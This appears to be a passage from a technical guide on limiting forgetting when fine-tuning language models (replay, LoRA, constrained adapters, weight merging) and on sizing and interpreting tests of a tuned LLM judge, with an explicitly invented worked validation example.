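Replay mixes general examples into the new training data. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used it when training Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, to add Welsh, British cultural knowledge and better use of a computer terminal. The unmodified model wrote 22% of the training examples, and some others came from its original training data. Training used LoRA with a rank of 16. The model's score on a terminal test rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, while its score on grade-school mathematics went from 93.6% to 94.0%.

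Drayson credits replay with preventing forgetting, but didn't train a version of the large model without it. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores fell with or without replay. Without it, instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and mathematics from 85.8% to 81.7%. With it, instruction following fell only to 88.2%, but mathematics fell to 81.1%. Other settings also changed between these trials.

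*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a model to reason, then trained it further on ordinary instructions. Reasoning accuracy fell by 36.1 points, but by only 3.8 when 2 of the 32 examples in each batch were replayed from the earlier training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that an approximate form of replay reduced forgetting more than sevenfold while the model learned the new task equally well.

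Results for role-play are weaker. When *AdaMARP* (2026) added an equal amount of general instruction data to its role-play data for training a raw Llama model, the average role-play score rose by only 0.05, to 3.57. That score measures acting rather than judging, so it doesn't show whether the general data protected reasoning.

Results for LoRA, another common safeguard against forgetting, are mixed. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA caused the least forgetting of six similar methods in 9 of 12 settings. But its advantage over full fine-tuning can disappear when both learn the new task equally well. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small model trained on new medical questions with LoRA forgot 50.4% of the answers it had known, compared with 46.5% after full fine-tuning.

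Narrow LoRA training can destroy a skill. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained raw Qwen2.5-7B on single tasks. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 39.3 to 3.6 after training on contract clauses, to 0 after voice commands and to 33.4 after reading comprehension. The first two tasks require only a short label, as did the main task of Ashkboos and colleagues. But that team started from an instruction-tuned model and favoured gentle settings after searching for ones that preserved general ability.

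Tang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by attaching a small network that corrects the model's answers to general prompts and mostly stays inactive on the specialised task. This brought the three mathematics scores back to between 35.8 and 40.1. Llama recovered less, with its mathematics score falling from 19.9 to 0 and then returning to about 8 to 11.

Developers can also restrict what an adapter may change. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, first record a model's internal activity while it solves mathematics problems. If the rows of a matrix *H* hold the inputs to one layer, they allow only weight changes Δ*W* for which

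$$H\,\Delta W^{\top} \approx 0$$

The layer then responds to those inputs almost exactly as before. The models learned new tasks about as well as with ordinary LoRA and kept nearly all their reasoning accuracy. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the method protects only the kinds of reasoning that the recorded examples represent.

Merging averages the original weights θ₀ with the tuned weights θ₁ after training:

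$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the tuned one. With LoRA, a developer can get the same result by multiplying the adapter by α, as *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) explains. Trying several values takes little compute because it needs no further training.

The best measured example comes from a model that matches images with text. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained it on one collection of bird pictures and tested it on another. Averaging the weights equally raised its score on the second collection from 71.6 to 82.3 and on the first from 91.1 to 91.5. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), by contrast, merging raised a very small language model's average score by about 0.1 points, too little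 to show a benefit.

Merging can also combine a judge with a specialist. *DogeRM* (2024) merged a general reward model with models trained on mathematics or code, and the merged model judged better. A developer could try the same with a role-tuned model, but would need to check that the merged judge didn't also have that model's weaknesses. If the role-tuned model has already lost other skills, distillation like KuaiRP's may work better.

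### How many test items are enough?

A developer should collect human labels for testing before training anything, because they may show that a prompted model is already good enough. Results from small tests can be misleading. Ashkboos and colleagues ran the same unmodified model three times on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, and it scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%.

Comparing two judges on the same items reduces the number needed, because only the items on which exactly one judge is right affect the difference. If *d* is the share of such items and δ the true difference in accuracy, the number of items needed is about

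$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a five-point difference, δ is 0.05.

| Items on which exactly one judge is right | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 30% | 930 |

If the judges saw different items and scored 75% and 80%, each judge would need about 1,090 items. If three annotators each spend a minute on every item, annotating 620 items takes 31 hours of work in total.

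The developer needs more items if many of them concern the same character. With 20 items per character and a correlation of 0.05 among those items, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 620 items become about 1,200. Adding characters is therefore better than adding items for each one.

### A worked validation

Suppose a developer has trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two replies users will prefer. The developer compares it with the same model before that training and with a prompted frontier model, one of the strongest general models available. Each test has 800 items. The results below are invented and show accuracy in per cent.

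| Test | Tuned judge | Starting model | Prompted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human labels, familiar characters | 81 | 64 | 74 |
| Unseen characters | 78 | 63 | 74 |
| Changed format, with each reply scored separately | 70 | 60 | 72 |
| Pairs in which the worse reply copies the profile | 58 | 61 | 79 |
| General reasoning | 66 | 68 | 88 |

If exactly one of the two judges is right on 25% of the items in each comparison, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. The tuned judge's seven-point lead over the frontier model on familiar characters would then almost certainly be real. Its four-point lead on unseen characters would probably be real too, but the true lead could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7.5 points.

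The tuned judge loses its lead when the format changes, so the developer should keep using direct comparisons. The copying test result is more serious because a role-playing model rewarded by this judge might learn to recite its profile. Training didn't fix this weakness, though it may not have caused it, since the three-point difference from the starting model could be chance.

On general reasoning, the tuned judge scored two points below its starting model. The true change could be anything from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.5-point gain, so the developer can't yet rule out a five-point loss. Testing on more reasoning items would settle this easily, because they need no human judgements.

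With these results, the developer could use the tuned judge to compare versions of familiar characters, but not to supply training rewards. Adding pairs with copied phrases to the training data might fix the main weakness. The developer would then need to test the judge on new pairs of this kind, because it may do well on familiar ones without having learned to handle copied phrases in general.

When a new role-playing model comes out, the developer should label a fresh set of its replies and test both the tuned judge and the frontier model on them. If both score four points lower than before, the new replies are probably harder to judge. If only the tuned judge does, it probably needs retraining.
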